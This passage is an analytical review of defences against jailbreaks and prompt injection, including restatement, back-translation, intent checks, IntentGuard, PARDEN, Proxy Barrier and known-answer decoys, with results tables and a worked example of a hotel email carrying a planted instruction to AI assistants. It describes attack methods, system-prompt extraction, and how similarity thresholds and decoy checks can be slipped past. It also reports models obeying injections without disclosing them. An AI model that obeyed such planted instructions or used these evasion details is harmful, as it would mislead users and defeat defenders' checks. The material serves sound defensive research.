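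There is no clear standard for judging whether a rewritten English question is correct, whereas a rewritten SQL query is correct if it returns the same data as the original. A study of Proxy Barrier, a defence that uses a decoy model, found that query rewriting led to answers with low similarity to the original answers.

### The hotel's email restated three ways

Suppose a hotel emails a guest to confirm two nights, ask for an arrival time by Friday and tell AI assistants to recommend the restaurant. A second model restates the email before the assistant summarises it for the user.

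| Restatement | What it keeps | What it loses | What becomes of the restaurant instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal paraphrase | The booking, the request and the deadline | The hotel's wording | It remains an instruction to AI assistants |
| Summary | The main facts, usually including the deadline | Whatever the summariser treats as minor | It may vanish, become a remark about the email, or come out as a recommendation |
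| Statement of intent | The hotel's aims | The number of nights, and perhaps the deadline | It becomes one of the hotel's aims, or drops out as a minor one |

The literal paraphrase is accurate but gives almost no protection. The user would be safer if the paraphraser dropped the restaurant sentence, but that would be a paraphrasing error.

A summary has a better chance of stopping the attack. It might omit the injected sentence, or mention that the email contains an instruction for AI assistants. Such a mention informs the assistant without giving it an order, so the assistant is probably less likely to obey. At worst, the summariser follows the instruction and recommends the restaurant in its own words. The assistant then gets a recommendation with no sign that the hotel wrote it, which is harder to ignore than the original email. ChatGPT made a similar mistake in 2023, without any attacker,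 when it answered prompts instead of paraphrasing them.

The statement of intent cannot replace the email, because the user needs the details, but it can be used for a check. A check for whether the hotel wants something harmful would pass the email, since promoting a restaurant harms nobody. A check for requests beyond the user's task could flag both the arrival time and the restaurant, because the user asked only for a summary. The email addresses the first request to the guest and the second to the assistant, but a short statement of intent can easily omit that difference.

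A one-sentence description can also omit the attack altogether. The email's main purpose is to confirm a booking, so the model will probably write that. The description would be accurate, but the model would write the same one for an email with no injection.

### Voting over several versions

A single restatement may preserve the attack, so Ji and colleagues use several. Their method, semantic smoothing, can alter a prompt in seven ways, including correcting its spelling, putting its verbs in the past tense, translating it into French, summarising it and paraphrasing it. A small trained network picks the alterations for each prompt. The protected model answers every altered copy, and a judging model labels each answer as a refusal or not. The user receives an answer chosen at random from those with the majority label.

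The table gives their results for Vicuna. The first three columns show attack success, and the last shows how often the model met explicit requirements in harmless prompts, such as writing only in lower case.

| Alteration | GCG, static | PAIR, static | PAIR, adaptive | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 76% | 46.8% |
| Paraphrase only | 12% | 40% | 64% | 40.7% |
| Summary only | 4% | 28% | 38% | 29.1% |
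| Chosen by the network | 2% | 20% | 34% | 44.2% |

Summaries stop more attacks than paraphrases because they leave out more of the input. A summary can drop the fictional setting that makes a jailbreak work, but it can also drop the user's request for lower-case text. Vicuna met over a third fewer requirements when it worked from summaries. In the adaptive test, where PAIR could try its prompts on the defended system, paraphrasing lowered its success rate only from 76% to 64%.

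The network does well on both counts because it mostly chooses summaries and reformatting for attacks, and spelling and tense changes for harmless prompts. In effect it has become an input classifier, and like other classifiers it may fail on unfamiliar attacks. Ji and colleagues trained it on GCG attacks, PAIR attacks and harmless prompts from the same collection that supplied the last column, though they kept the training and test prompts separate. It also reduced the success rate of AutoDAN, which was not in the training data, from 100% to 26% for static attacks and from 90% to 42% for adaptive ones.

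Two years later, the method failed on a harder set of attacks. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 plain-language jailbreaks, mostly role-play and invented scenarios, from more than 40 public sources and tested them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Before looking at the results, they predicted that every rewritten copy would keep the harmful intent.

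Without a defence, 13.33% of the attacks succeeded on average. With semantic smoothing and seven copies of each prompt, 16.00% did. Four of the six models refused every attack without the defence, so nearly all the successes came from the other two. The success rate rose from 56% to 62.5% on IBM's Granite 4.1 and from 24% to 32% on Microsoft's Phi-4. Pratap and colleagues take such increases as evidence that defences can make a model less safe. With only 100 to 200 conversations per model, differences of this size could be due to chance, but there is no sign of protection. The attackers used prompts already in circulation and did not adapt them to the defence.

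Pratap and colleagues also tested a method related to paraphrasing that hides 30% of the words at random and has the model fill the gaps. Average attack success fell slightly, to 10.66%. The rate dropped to 28% for Granite but rose to 36% for Phi-4. They argue that the visible words of a role-play prompt nearly determine the missing ones, so a model that fills the gaps well reconstructs the attack.

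Voting across paraphrased copies of an input helps if the copies fail independently. But seven paraphrases of a clear instruction all contain that instruction, so the vote gives the same result as running the protected model on any one of them.

### Working back from a draft answer

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, infer the user's request from the protected model's answer rather than from the prompt. The protected model first drafts an answer, which the user does not yet see. If the draft is a refusal, the system refuses. Otherwise, a second model reads only the draft and infers a request that could have produced it, choosing the most harmful if there are several candidates. The protected model is then given the inferred request. If it refuses, the system refuses the original prompt too, and if it complies, the user gets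 the draft.

The attacker writes the prompt but controls the draft only indirectly. If a long story leads a model to draft a plan for a theft, the draft still plainly describes a theft, so the request inferred from it will probably be a short one for such a plan. Most models with safety training refuse that request when it comes without the story. Ordinary users lose no detail, because the restatement never replaces their prompt.

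The second model sometimes guesses badly, and a bad guess can get a harmless prompt refused. To catch these cases, the system measures how well the inferred request $S'$ predicts the draft $O$. It averages the log-probability that the protected model gives to the first $N$ tokens of the draft:

$$l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(O_i \mid S', O_1, \ldots, O_{i-1})$$

If $l$ is below −2, the system ignores the guess and returns the draft. Without this filter, the defence lowered the average quality of Vicuna's answers to harmless prompts from 6.80 to 6.11 on a scale from 1 to 10. With the filter, the average was 6.34. Paraphrasing kept the average higher, at 6.69, but was a far worse defence against most of the attacks.

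| Attack and protected model | No defence | Paraphrasing | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Vicuna | 92% | 16% | 2% |
| AutoDAN, Vicuna | 96% | 70% | 4% |
| PAIR, static, Vicuna | 92% | 20% | 6% |
| PAIR, adaptive, Vicuna | 92% | 96% | 44% |
| PAIR, adaptive, GPT-3.5 | 64% | 36% | 24% |

These attack success rates are probably too low, because a judging model rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 10 and only a 10 counted as a successful attack. The comparison between the defences is more informative, especially in the adaptive rows. Paraphrasing gave Vicuna no protection once PAIR could test its prompts against the defence, while back-translation still stopped about half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

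Generating the second answer roughly doubled the running time on harmless prompts, from 42 seconds with no defence to 87. Stopping it after 20 tokens, usually enough to recognise a refusal, reduced the time to 50 seconds.

The method relies on the protected model to refuse harmful requests. Wang, Bai and colleagues note that it may not work for a model that never learned to do so, and that a draft written in cipher could prevent the second model from inferring the request. The method is also poorly suited to prompt injection. If an injected instruction makes the assistant recommend the hotel's restaurant, the inferred request will be something like a summary of a booking with a dining suggestion, which the model would have no reason to refuse.

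### Stating the intent in parallel

Back-translation can't start until the protected model has drafted a response. *SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids that wait by sending the prompt to the protected model and a second model at the same time. The protected model begins its answer, but the software holds it back until the second model has found nothing wrong. The paper compares two sets of instructions for the second model, one to quote any part of the prompt that breaks the safety rules, and the other to summarise the prompt's true intent in one sentence and then judge that sentence.

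The table averages attack success over ten kinds of jailbreak, with the same model in both roles.

| Model | No second model | Quoting the harmful part | Stating the intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5% | 59.8% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4 | 31.5% | 5.0% | 9.4% |

GPT-3.5 was nearly useless as a judge unless it first wrote down the prompt's intent, whereas GPT-4 did slightly better without that step. Stating the intent seems to make up for a weakness in the model, while a stronger model may lose information by compressing the prompt. However, the intent check reduced answers to ordinary prompts less than the quoting check did. GPT-4 answered 97.3% of these prompts on its own, 97.0% with the intent check and 94.6% with the quoting check.

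Stating the intent matters most when the prompt contains no harmful passage to quote, as with DrAttack, which splits a request into harmless-looking pieces. Wang, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 label 38,961 prompts and used most of its outputs to train two small Llama 2 models, one to quote the harmful passage and one to state the prompt's intent. Of the DrAttack prompts aimed at GPT-3.5, the quoting model missed 78% and the intent model missed 18%. The small models delayed ordinary prompts by about a hundredth of a second or less.

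Both small models did badly in Bengali, where the intent model missed 58% of harmful prompts. It was trained only on English data, so it had the same weakness as an English-only classifier.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the stated intents by comparing numerical representations of the texts. For all ten kinds of attack, the intents that the model identified as harmful were more similar to the attacker's original request than the disguised prompts were. In the role-play category, the similarity was 0.69 for the disguised prompts and 0.92 for the intents. This is good evidence that the model often identifies the request behind the disguise. But the comparison includes only intents that the model identified as harmful, and it doesn't show whether they match what the protected model would do.

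A defence can also state the intent of each message correctly but miss the intent of the conversation. Pratap and colleagues tested attacks that spread a harmful request over four turns, some of which were harmless on their own. Even with a monitor that checked the whole conversation after every turn, these attacks succeeded 42.1% of the time on average and worked on all four models that had refused every attack sent as a single message.

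### Asking the protected model what it will do

*Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) has the protected model state its own intent instead of using a second model, which can only guess how the protected model will respond. The system, IntentGuard, inserts text at the start and end of the model's reasoning that leads it to list the instructions it is about to follow. Software then looks for the source of each listed instruction. If one comes from outside material, the system hides the passage containing it and runs the model again.

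An assistant that is only summarising the hotel's email does not need to list the request for an arrival time, so the request does not trigger an alarm. If the assistant is about to recommend the restaurant and includes this in its list, the software can trace the instruction to the email.

On AgentDojo, the set of simulated agent tasks that Meta also used, adaptive PAIR attacks on the open model Qwen3-32B succeeded 72.3% of the time without a defence and 9.2% of the time with IntentGuard. The model completed 77.3% of its ordinary tasks with or without IntentGuard. On a second benchmark, which tests web browsing, ordinary task completion fell from 84% to 81%.

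Kang and colleagues then compared the lists with what the model did under attack. The two agreed for 83.8% of instructions, meaning the model either listed an instruction and carried it out or did neither. For another 5.3%, it listed the instruction and tried to follow it but called the tool incorrectly. It carried out the remaining 10.9% without listing them. Most instructions in the test were never carried out, so these unlisted ones made up 36% of those that were. Some were presumably the user's own instructions, where an omission does no harm, but the rest were injections that the model obeyed and did not report.

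## Decoy models that must repeat the input word for word

IntentGuard relies on a model to list the instructions it is about to follow, and some of those lists were incomplete. A decoy model, by contrast, only has to do a task whose result ordinary software can check. Copying is convenient because the correct output is the input itself.

### PARDEN, which repeats the answer

An early defence of this kind checks the model's answer instead of the user's prompt. In *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* (2024), Zhang, Zhang and Foerster let a safety-trained model answer a prompt, then gave it the answer in brackets and asked it to repeat the text. If the copy is close to the original answer, the user sees the original. Otherwise, the user sees the attempted copy, which is usually a refusal.

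A model may refuse to repeat a harmful answer it has just written, and Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. They point out that a model writes one token at a time, so a jailbreak that makes it open with agreement can carry it through the rest of a harmful answer. When the model repeats the answer, it has the whole text from the start. They also argue that safety training gives models a lot of practice at refusing and very little at labelling text as harmful, so a request to repeat makes better use of that training than a yes-or-no question does.

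BLEU, a machine translation score based on the short word sequences that two texts share, measured how closely each copy matched the original. Copies of harmless answers averaged 0.946, and copies of harmful ones 0.435. On Llama 2 7B, a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful answers wrongly flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones. When the same model instead answered a yes-or-no question about harm, it wrongly flagged 24.8% of the harmless answers.

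PARDEN fails if the model has no safety training. Mistral 7B produced harmful content whenever someone asked for it, and copied it just as readily. In four of five tests, a threshold low enough to let any harmless answers through also let through more than 10% of the harmful ones. Even a well-trained model copies text that is harmful only in its purpose, such as a fake product review. It would also copy a summary that recommends the hotel's restaurant.

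### Moving the test to the input

*Proxy Barrier* (Ribeiro, Brito and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that sends the user's input to a decoy model, called a proxy, with instructions to reproduce it exactly and answer no questions. Four worked examples follow the instructions, two of which contain commands that the proxy should copy rather than carry out. Software then compares the copy with the input. If they are similar enough, it sends the original input to the protected model. Otherwise, it blocks the input.

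The method assumes that an attack strong enough to take over the protected model will also take over the proxy, which will then do something other than copy. An attack that doesn't distract the proxy should therefore not affect the protected model either. Ribeiro and colleagues compare the proxy to a honeypot, a computer that defenders leave exposed so that intruders reveal themselves by breaking in. The method doesn't need a list of known attacks, since it blocks any input that the proxy fails to copy.

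The proxy and the protected model may react differently to an attack, even when they are the same model, because the proxy is told to copy its input and the protected model is told to do something else. Ribeiro and colleagues first used the same model for both roles, and some attacks still got through. They suspected randomness in the outputs, so they varied the proxy's temperature, the setting that controls it, from 0 to 1. Exact leakage of the system prompt stayed between 3% and 6%, with no clear trend, so the difference in instructions is the more likely cause.

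A proxy can also fail to copy its input because it refuses to repeat something harmful, which is the behaviour PARDEN relies on. The comparison gives a low score in either case, so the jailbreak results are hard to interpret. This matters less for an injection such as the hotel's, which contains nothing that a model would refuse to repeat.

The proxy receives the whole conversation, not just the latest message. Otherwise an attacker could set up a trigger in one message and use it in a later one that looks harmless on its own.

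### What a score of 0.95 allows

The software compares the texts using ROUGE-L, a measure originally meant for evaluating summaries. It depends on their longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. Suppose the original has $m$ words, the copy has $n$ words and the longest common subsequence has $L$. Recall is $L/m$, precision is $L/n$, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean:

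$$F_1 = \frac{2(L/m)(L/n)}{L/m + L/n} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Proxy Barrier forwards the input if this score is at least 0.95. Ribeiro and colleagues allow some error so that small formatting changes don't block harmless messages.

If the proxy leaves out a share $d$ of the words and adds nothing, then $n$ and $L$ both equal $(1-d)m$, and the score becomes

$$F_1 = \frac{2(1-d)}{2-d}$$

This is at least 0.95 when $d$ is at most $2/21$, so about 9.5% of the text can be missing before the software blocks the input. By the same calculation, a proxy that copies everything can add at most about 10.5% to the text. If it replaces words one for one, the limit is 5%.

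Suppose the hotel's email has 200 words and the instruction to recommend the restaurant has 15. If the proxy drops the instruction and copies the rest, 7.5% of the text is missing and the score is 0.961. If the proxy copies the whole email and then adds a 20-word recommendation, the score is 0.952. In both cases the injection has changed the proxy's output, but the email still passes and the assistant receives it with the injection intact. On a 2,000-word web page, the proxy could drop about 190 words and the page would still pass.

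The same threshold blocks a message of fewer than 20 words if the decoy model replaces a single word when repeating it.

The allowance probably made little difference in the experiments, because most attacks were short messages and a proxy that obeyed one would write something quite different from the input. It could matter a great deal for emails and web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues describe their method as a defence against indirect attacks, but every attack they tested came in the user's own messages.

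### Extracting the system prompt

The main experiment measured how often an attacker could make a model reveal its system prompt. Ribeiro and colleagues used 1,000 texts from Unnatural Instructions, a collection of mostly machine-written tasks, as system prompts and paired each with one of 200 attacks. Half the attacks came from earlier research, and the other half added a request to disguise the output, such as by translating it. After each attack, a second message pressed the model to try again.

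They counted a leak as exact if every sentence of the system prompt appeared in the output, and used a language model to judge the disguised outputs. They also tried a defensive prompt, which marks off the system prompt with tags and tells the model to keep it secret. The table gives the percentage of exact leaks when the same model served as both proxy and protected model. The last column gives the false positive rate on 1,000 harmless prompts, also from Unnatural Instructions.

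| Model in both roles | No defence | Defensive prompt | Proxy | Proxy and defensive prompt | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 17.3 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 84.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.7 | 14.2 | 11.4 | 7.4 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.1 | 9.2 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3 405B | 32.4 | 1.3 | 10.4 | 0.4 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 21.3 | 0.2 | 21.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 23.4 | 0.3 | 23.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

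Ribeiro and colleagues claim up to 98.8% effectiveness, which is the relative reduction from 32.4% to 0.4% on the 405B model with the proxy and the defensive prompt combined. The defensive prompt alone gives a 96.0% reduction, and the proxy alone gives 67.9%. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives 98.7%, although the proxy had no effect there. They list GPT-4's effectiveness as 0%, which fairly describes the proxy but is not what their formula gives.

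Adding the proxy to the defensive prompt reduces leaks further. This is clearer for approximate leaks, in which most of the system prompt gets out. On the 405B model, the rate of these leaks fell from 44.6% to 17.2% with the defensive prompt alone, to 20.7% with the proxy alone and to 4.4% with both. The two defences evidently miss different attacks, which is a good reason to combine them.

The last column matters because blocking messages at random would also reduce leaks. The 1B proxy stopped every leak only because it could hardly copy anything. The 8B proxy blocked 45.8% of harmless prompts and cut exact leaks by 64%, which is only somewhat better than blocking at random. The 405B proxy blocked 19.0% and cut leaks by 68%, so it was much better at telling attacks from harmless prompts.

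To guard against this danger, a developer could also compare the model's output with the system prompt and block any answer that repeats most of it. This filter allowed exact leaks at rates of 2.3%, 3.8% and 6.2% on the 8B, 70B and 405B models, which was lower than the proxy alone, but it allowed more approximate leaks than the proxy on the two larger models. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), output filtering survived 500 rounds of attack, while every defence that relied on the model's own behaviour failed in under 300.

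Ribeiro and colleagues exclude automated attacks from their claims because they believe such attacks require access to the model's internals. But an attacker can also learn from a model's answers. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) covers two automated attacks that use earlier interactions to refine their queries. Against four undefended models, these attacks recovered system prompts with exact-match scores of 0.73 to 0.95. Proxy Barrier's experiments do not test a comparable attack.

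### Models that copy everything

As proxies, GPT-4 and Gemini 2 Flash copied every prompt, so they blocked no harmless prompts and no attacks. But as protected models, they revealed their system prompts in more than a fifth of the tests. A model that copies an attack perfectly can still obey it when given a different task. A successful copy is therefore weak evidence that an input is safe, even for the model that made the copy.

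Researchers had already found that a model's size affects how well it can copy instructions without obeying them. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports on a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. In one winning entry, models had to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them. The smallest models couldn't do the basic task. Models trained with about $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations managed it, but those trained with more did worse as they began to follow the commands.

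A decoy has to be in this last group, able to copy ordinary text but still distractible. Later models may not be distractible enough. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that on some of the contest's tasks, performance recovered in still larger models, which could ignore the distraction and do the intended task. When used as proxies, GPT-4 and Gemini 2 Flash behaved the same way. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) retested the contest's tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini and found that more reasoning mostly left performance unchanged or improved it. As models get better at ignoring distractions, the defender may have to keep an old one as the decoy or deliberately train a weak one.

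Results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which reason before answering, support the same conclusion. With each model as its own proxy, exact leaks fell only from 38.9% to 31.1% for the 14B version and from 38.1% to 24.2% for the 32B version. For the largest version, with 235 billion parameters, they rose from 38.4% to 58.0%. Ribeiro and colleagues do not explain the increase. A filter that either blocks a message or forwards it unchanged can't create a leak from a single message. Blocking the first message may have changed the conversation the model received on the second turn, or the two tests may have differed in some other way.

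Ribeiro and colleagues tested three harder alternatives to word-for-word copying with Llama 3 70B in a simplified version of the experiment, and all three blocked more harmless prompts. With copying, 10% of attacks caused exact leaks and 4% of harmless prompts were blocked. Translation into Spanish was worse on both counts, at 12% and 16%. Shuffling the words, for which the software required only an 80% overlap between the sets of words, reduced leaks to 1% but raised false positives to 15%. Encoding the text in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, stopped every leak but blocked 56% of harmless prompts.

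Ribeiro and colleagues say shuffling works because it breaks up embedded instructions. But the protected model still receives the words in their original order. A simpler explanation is that shuffling is harder than copying, so the decoy fails more often on both attacks and harmless prompts.

### Matching the proxy to the protected model

Ribeiro and colleagues used Llama 3 405B to guard GPT-4 and Gemini 2 Flash because those two models could not serve as their own proxies. They also used it to guard the smaller Llama models. The table gives exact leaks as percentages.

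| Protected model | No proxy | Itself as proxy | Llama 3 405B as proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 17.3 | 0 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.7 | 11 | 14 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.1 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 21.3 | 21 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 23.4 | 23 | 0 |

The 405B proxy eliminated exact leaks from the two closed models. The smaller Llamas leaked more with the 405B proxy than when each served as its own proxy, but still less than half as often as with no proxy. The 1B model got a perfect score as its own proxy by blocking nearly everything, so its result isn't very informative. The 70B result is more informative because the 70B and 405B proxies blocked similar shares of harmless prompts. The 70B model leaked half as often with itself as the proxy as it did with the 405B proxy. Some attacks that the 405B model copied correctly must have worked on the 70B model, which would have failed to copy them.

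Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that a proxy is effective only for models of equal or greater capacity. They believe larger models are generally easier to attack with prompt injection, so a smaller proxy can intercept attacks on any larger model. The evidence for this rule is thin. GPT-4 was useless as its own proxy, even though the proxy and the protected model had equal capacity. The smaller models in the test were all Llamas, while the two supposedly larger ones came from other companies, so the results can't separate the effect of size from differences in training. OpenAI and Google have not published the sizes of the two closed models.

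The defender needs a proxy that fails on the attacks that would work on the protected model. Model size is at best a rough guide to whether it will, so the defender has to test each particular pair, and test it again whenever either model changes.

The rule also does little to support the claim that Proxy Barrier is lightweight. The best proxy had 405 billion parameters, about 4,700 times as many as the larger version of the Prompt Guard 2 classifier. A proxy has to write out the whole input, while a classifier returns a single score. Using the same model as both the proxy and the model it protects roughly doubles the time and cost of each query. A 405B proxy may well cost more to run than Gemini 2 Flash, which Google sells as a fast, cheap model.

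### Harmless text that the proxy fails to copy

A false positive rate of 19% is too high for most uses, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that it could considerably worsen the user's experience. By contrast, the 405B proxy blocked nothing when they tested it on 50 machine-written conversations about subjects such as coding and mathematics. Each conversation had 20 turns and about 4,000 tokens, and they ran the proxy on the first turn, then the first two, and so on up to the full length.

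They suggest that earlier messages help the proxy recognise an oddly phrased request as harmless. But the proxy also blocked none of the conversations at the first turn, when there were no earlier messages. At a failure rate of 19%, the chance of no failures in 50 independent prompts is less than 1 in 30,000. The opening messages must therefore have been easier to copy than the prompts in the other test, which were self-contained tasks that a proxy may carry out instead of copying.

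Fifty conversations are also too few to establish that the false positive rate is zero. A proxy that wrongly blocked 5% of such conversations would still block none of the 50 about one time in thirteen. The 70B proxy's false positive rate also varied between tests, from 24.2% in the main experiment to 4.0% in the simplified one. A developer would have to measure the rate on the application's own traffic.

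Some harmless text is hard for any model to copy. In another task from the contest in *Inverse Scaling*, models had to repeat sentences that contained a typing error or an altered quotation. Larger models were more likely to correct the text, and training to follow instructions could make this worse. If a proxy corrects one word in a short message, the defence will block that message.

Repetitive text also causes errors. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings made up of two symbols and lists of simulated measurements. All three miscopied a substantial share, and they often copied fewer than half of the longer inputs correctly. Accuracy fell as the strings became more repetitive. Wen and colleagues think that a model finds its place by searching the input for the words it has just written,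 and that repetition gives it several matching places. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Copying Under Repetition*, that leading models copy random text almost perfectly but may stop early or run on when the same character repeats many times.

These tests required perfect copies, but Proxy Barrier allows small errors. It would accept a copy of a long table with one wrong digit, but would block the table if the copy left out the last tenth. Such omissions are much more of a problem for log files and spreadsheets than for ordinary messages, so GPT-4's perfect record on harmless prompts may not extend to them.

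Models can also miscopy ordinary documents. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and code, as well as random strings. Three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters got 51.9% exactly right on average, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got only 56.0% on contracts. The task was harder than repeating a whole input, because the models had to find each passage first and put some passages in a set format. But some errors were plain copying mistakes, such as changing a capital letter to lower case in the middle of a string.

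PARDEN reduces copying errors by having the model repeat only the beginning of a text. Copies of the first 60 tokens separated harmful from harmless answers slightly better than complete copies did, because errors accumulated in long copies. A partial copy is enough for PARDEN because the model has the whole answer before it starts copying, and any refusal usually comes at the start. Partial copies would be riskier for Proxy Barrier, since a proxy might copy most of an email correctly before an instruction near the end disrupted the copy. Known-answer detection avoids long copies by asking the decoy for a short secret instead.

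### Jailbreaks

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested 280 jailbreak prompts from JailBreakV-28K, a public collection, and used a language model to judge whether the answers were harmful. Llama 3 405B was the proxy for GPT-4 and Gemini 2 Flash, while each Llama model served as its own proxy.

| Protected model | Successful jailbreaks, no defence | With Prompt Guard 2 | With Proxy Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
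| Llama 3 70B | 149 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 140 | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 3 405B | 139 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 122 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Proxy Barrier let through five attacks and Prompt Guard nine, out of 1,400 attempts, which is too small a difference to rank them. Ribeiro and colleagues did not test the two on the same harmless prompts, so the comparison leaves out Proxy Barrier's main weakness. Still, it is impressive that a general-purpose model instructed to copy its input stopped attacks as well as a detector trained on jailbreaks.

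The result doesn't show why the proxies failed to copy these prompts. They may have lost track of the task, as the honeypot argument predicts, or they may have refused to repeat harmful text. Testing the same harmful requests without the jailbreaks would help distinguish these explanations. If the proxies also failed to copy those, Proxy Barrier would be working largely as a harm classifier here, and its success would be a poor guide to how it handles injections with harmless content.

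### Training a proxy to be fooled

Developers normally train models to resist attacks, but a decoy detects more attacks if it obeys more of them. Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to copy 700 harmless inputs and obey 400 attacks. Half of the attacks were attempts to extract the system prompt, and half were jailbreaks.

They then wrote 100 attacks aimed at Proxy Barrier itself and had GPT-4 produce variations, for a total of 800. Some presented the attack as a request to repeat something, some encoded it, and some spread it over several messages. Others contained conditional instructions, which exploit the difference between the proxy's system prompt and the protected model's.

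| Defence | Successful attacks out of 800 | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 152 | – |
| Proxy without fine-tuning | 15 | 45.8% |
| Fine-tuned proxy | 1 | 24.5% |

Fine-tuning increased detection and reduced false positives, whereas moving a threshold improves one but worsens the other. The trained proxy blocked more harmless prompts than the 405B model, but it has only a fiftieth of the parameters. These results are the study's best support for using a small proxy.

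The fact that only one attack succeeded is weak evidence that the defence works, because only 152 of the 800 attacks worked without a defence, and many were variations on the same 100 texts. It is also unclear how much the test attacks differed from the training attacks. The main text describes strategies such as conditional instructions as part of the test, but an appendix presents samples of the same strategies as fine-tuning examples. If the proxy was trained on these strategies, the test would show how well it recognises familiar kinds of attack.

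Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the defence remains effective against attackers who know about it. The attackers in their study did know how it worked, but the study does not describe a further round in which they revised the 799 attacks that failed.

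## Decoy models given a known answer or watched for changed behaviour

Known-answer detection gives the decoy much less to repeat than Proxy Barrier does. The defender generates a short random string, called the key, and tells the decoy to return it once and ignore the untrusted text that follows. If the key is missing from the decoy's output, the software assumes that something in the text kept the decoy from following this instruction, and flags the text as an injection.

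*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea to a 2022 post by Yohei Nakajima. In 2023, *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* turned it into a defined procedure that uses a key of seven random characters.

### The rule and its four outcomes

Let $s_d$ be the detection instruction, $k$ the key, $g$ the decoy and $x$ the untrusted text, and let $\|$ join two texts. The software flags $x$ if

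$$k \notin g(s_d \,\|\, x)$$

| Untrusted text | Key in the output? | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Yes | The decoy ignored the text, as instructed | The text correctly passes |
| Harmless | No | Something harmless, such as a question or a polite request, distracted the decoy | False positive |
| Contains an injection | No | The decoy lost its task to the injection | The software catches the attack |
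| Contains an injection | Yes | The decoy kept to its task, or did both tasks | The attack reaches the protected model |

The hotel's email could end up in the second row even without the sentence about the restaurant, because it asks for an arrival time.

Seven random capital letters allow about 8 billion keys, so an attacker can't write the right one into an email in advance. Unlike Proxy Barrier, this check also needs no similarity threshold. But the email passes if the key appears anywhere in the output, even if the decoy then recommends the restaurant. A stricter rule would accept only the key by itself, but would probably produce more false positives when decoys add harmless text.

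### Decoys without special training

The method's accuracy depends heavily on which model is the decoy. Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested it with five open models on 5,000 harmless texts and 5,000 with injections. Each injection asked a simple question with one right answer. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on 1,000 of the injected texts, in which each model did the user's task with no defence. An attack counted as successful if the output contained the answer to the injected question.

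| Model | Harmless texts flagged as decoy | Injections missed as decoy | Attacks that succeeded on it, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | 7.9% | 48.8% | 85.9% |
| Dolly-7B | 81.1% | 8.4% | 72.1% |
| Falcon-7B | 81.8% | 3.8% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.5% | 43.8% | 67.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 99.5% | 60.8% |

Dolly and Falcon caught most injections, but they also failed to repeat the key on four out of five harmless texts. They were probably just bad at following the detection instruction when any text came after it.

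The Llama 3 result is more troubling for the method. As a decoy, the model almost always returned the key, yet three in five of the attacks worked on it when it had a user's task to do, so nearly all of those successful attacks must have passed its own check. One possible reason is that the model returned the key and then also answered the injected question. Zhong and colleagues' scoring would count that as a successful attack, while the detection rule would count the text as clean.

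### Training the decoy against a simulated attacker

DataSentinel keeps the detection rule but trains the decoy to detect injections. Liu and colleagues frame the training as a contest between an attacker, who changes the injected text, and a defender, who changes the decoy.

Both sides use a measure of how unlikely the decoy is to return the key:

$$\ell_g(x) = -\sum_i \log P_g(k_i \mid s_d, x, k_1, \ldots, k_{i-1})$$

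Here $k_i$ is the $i$-th token of the key. The value is near zero if the decoy is almost certain to return the key, and large if the text has distracted it. A second measure, $\ell_f(x)$, shows in the same way how unlikely the protected model $f$ is to produce the output the attacker wants. The full training problem is

$$\min_g \left[ \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{attacks}} \; \max_{x_c} \big( -\ell_g(x_c) - \alpha\, \ell_f(x_c) \big) \; + \; \beta \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{harmless } x} \ell_g(x) \right]$$

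The inner step, the maximum, holds the decoy fixed and changes the injected text $x_c$. It searches for the worst case for the defence, which is text that controls the protected model while the decoy still returns the key. The outer step, the minimum, holds those texts fixed and adjusts the decoy's parameters so that the decoy fails to return the key on them but still returns it on harmless text. The protected model never changes. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the goals, and Liu and colleagues set both to 1.

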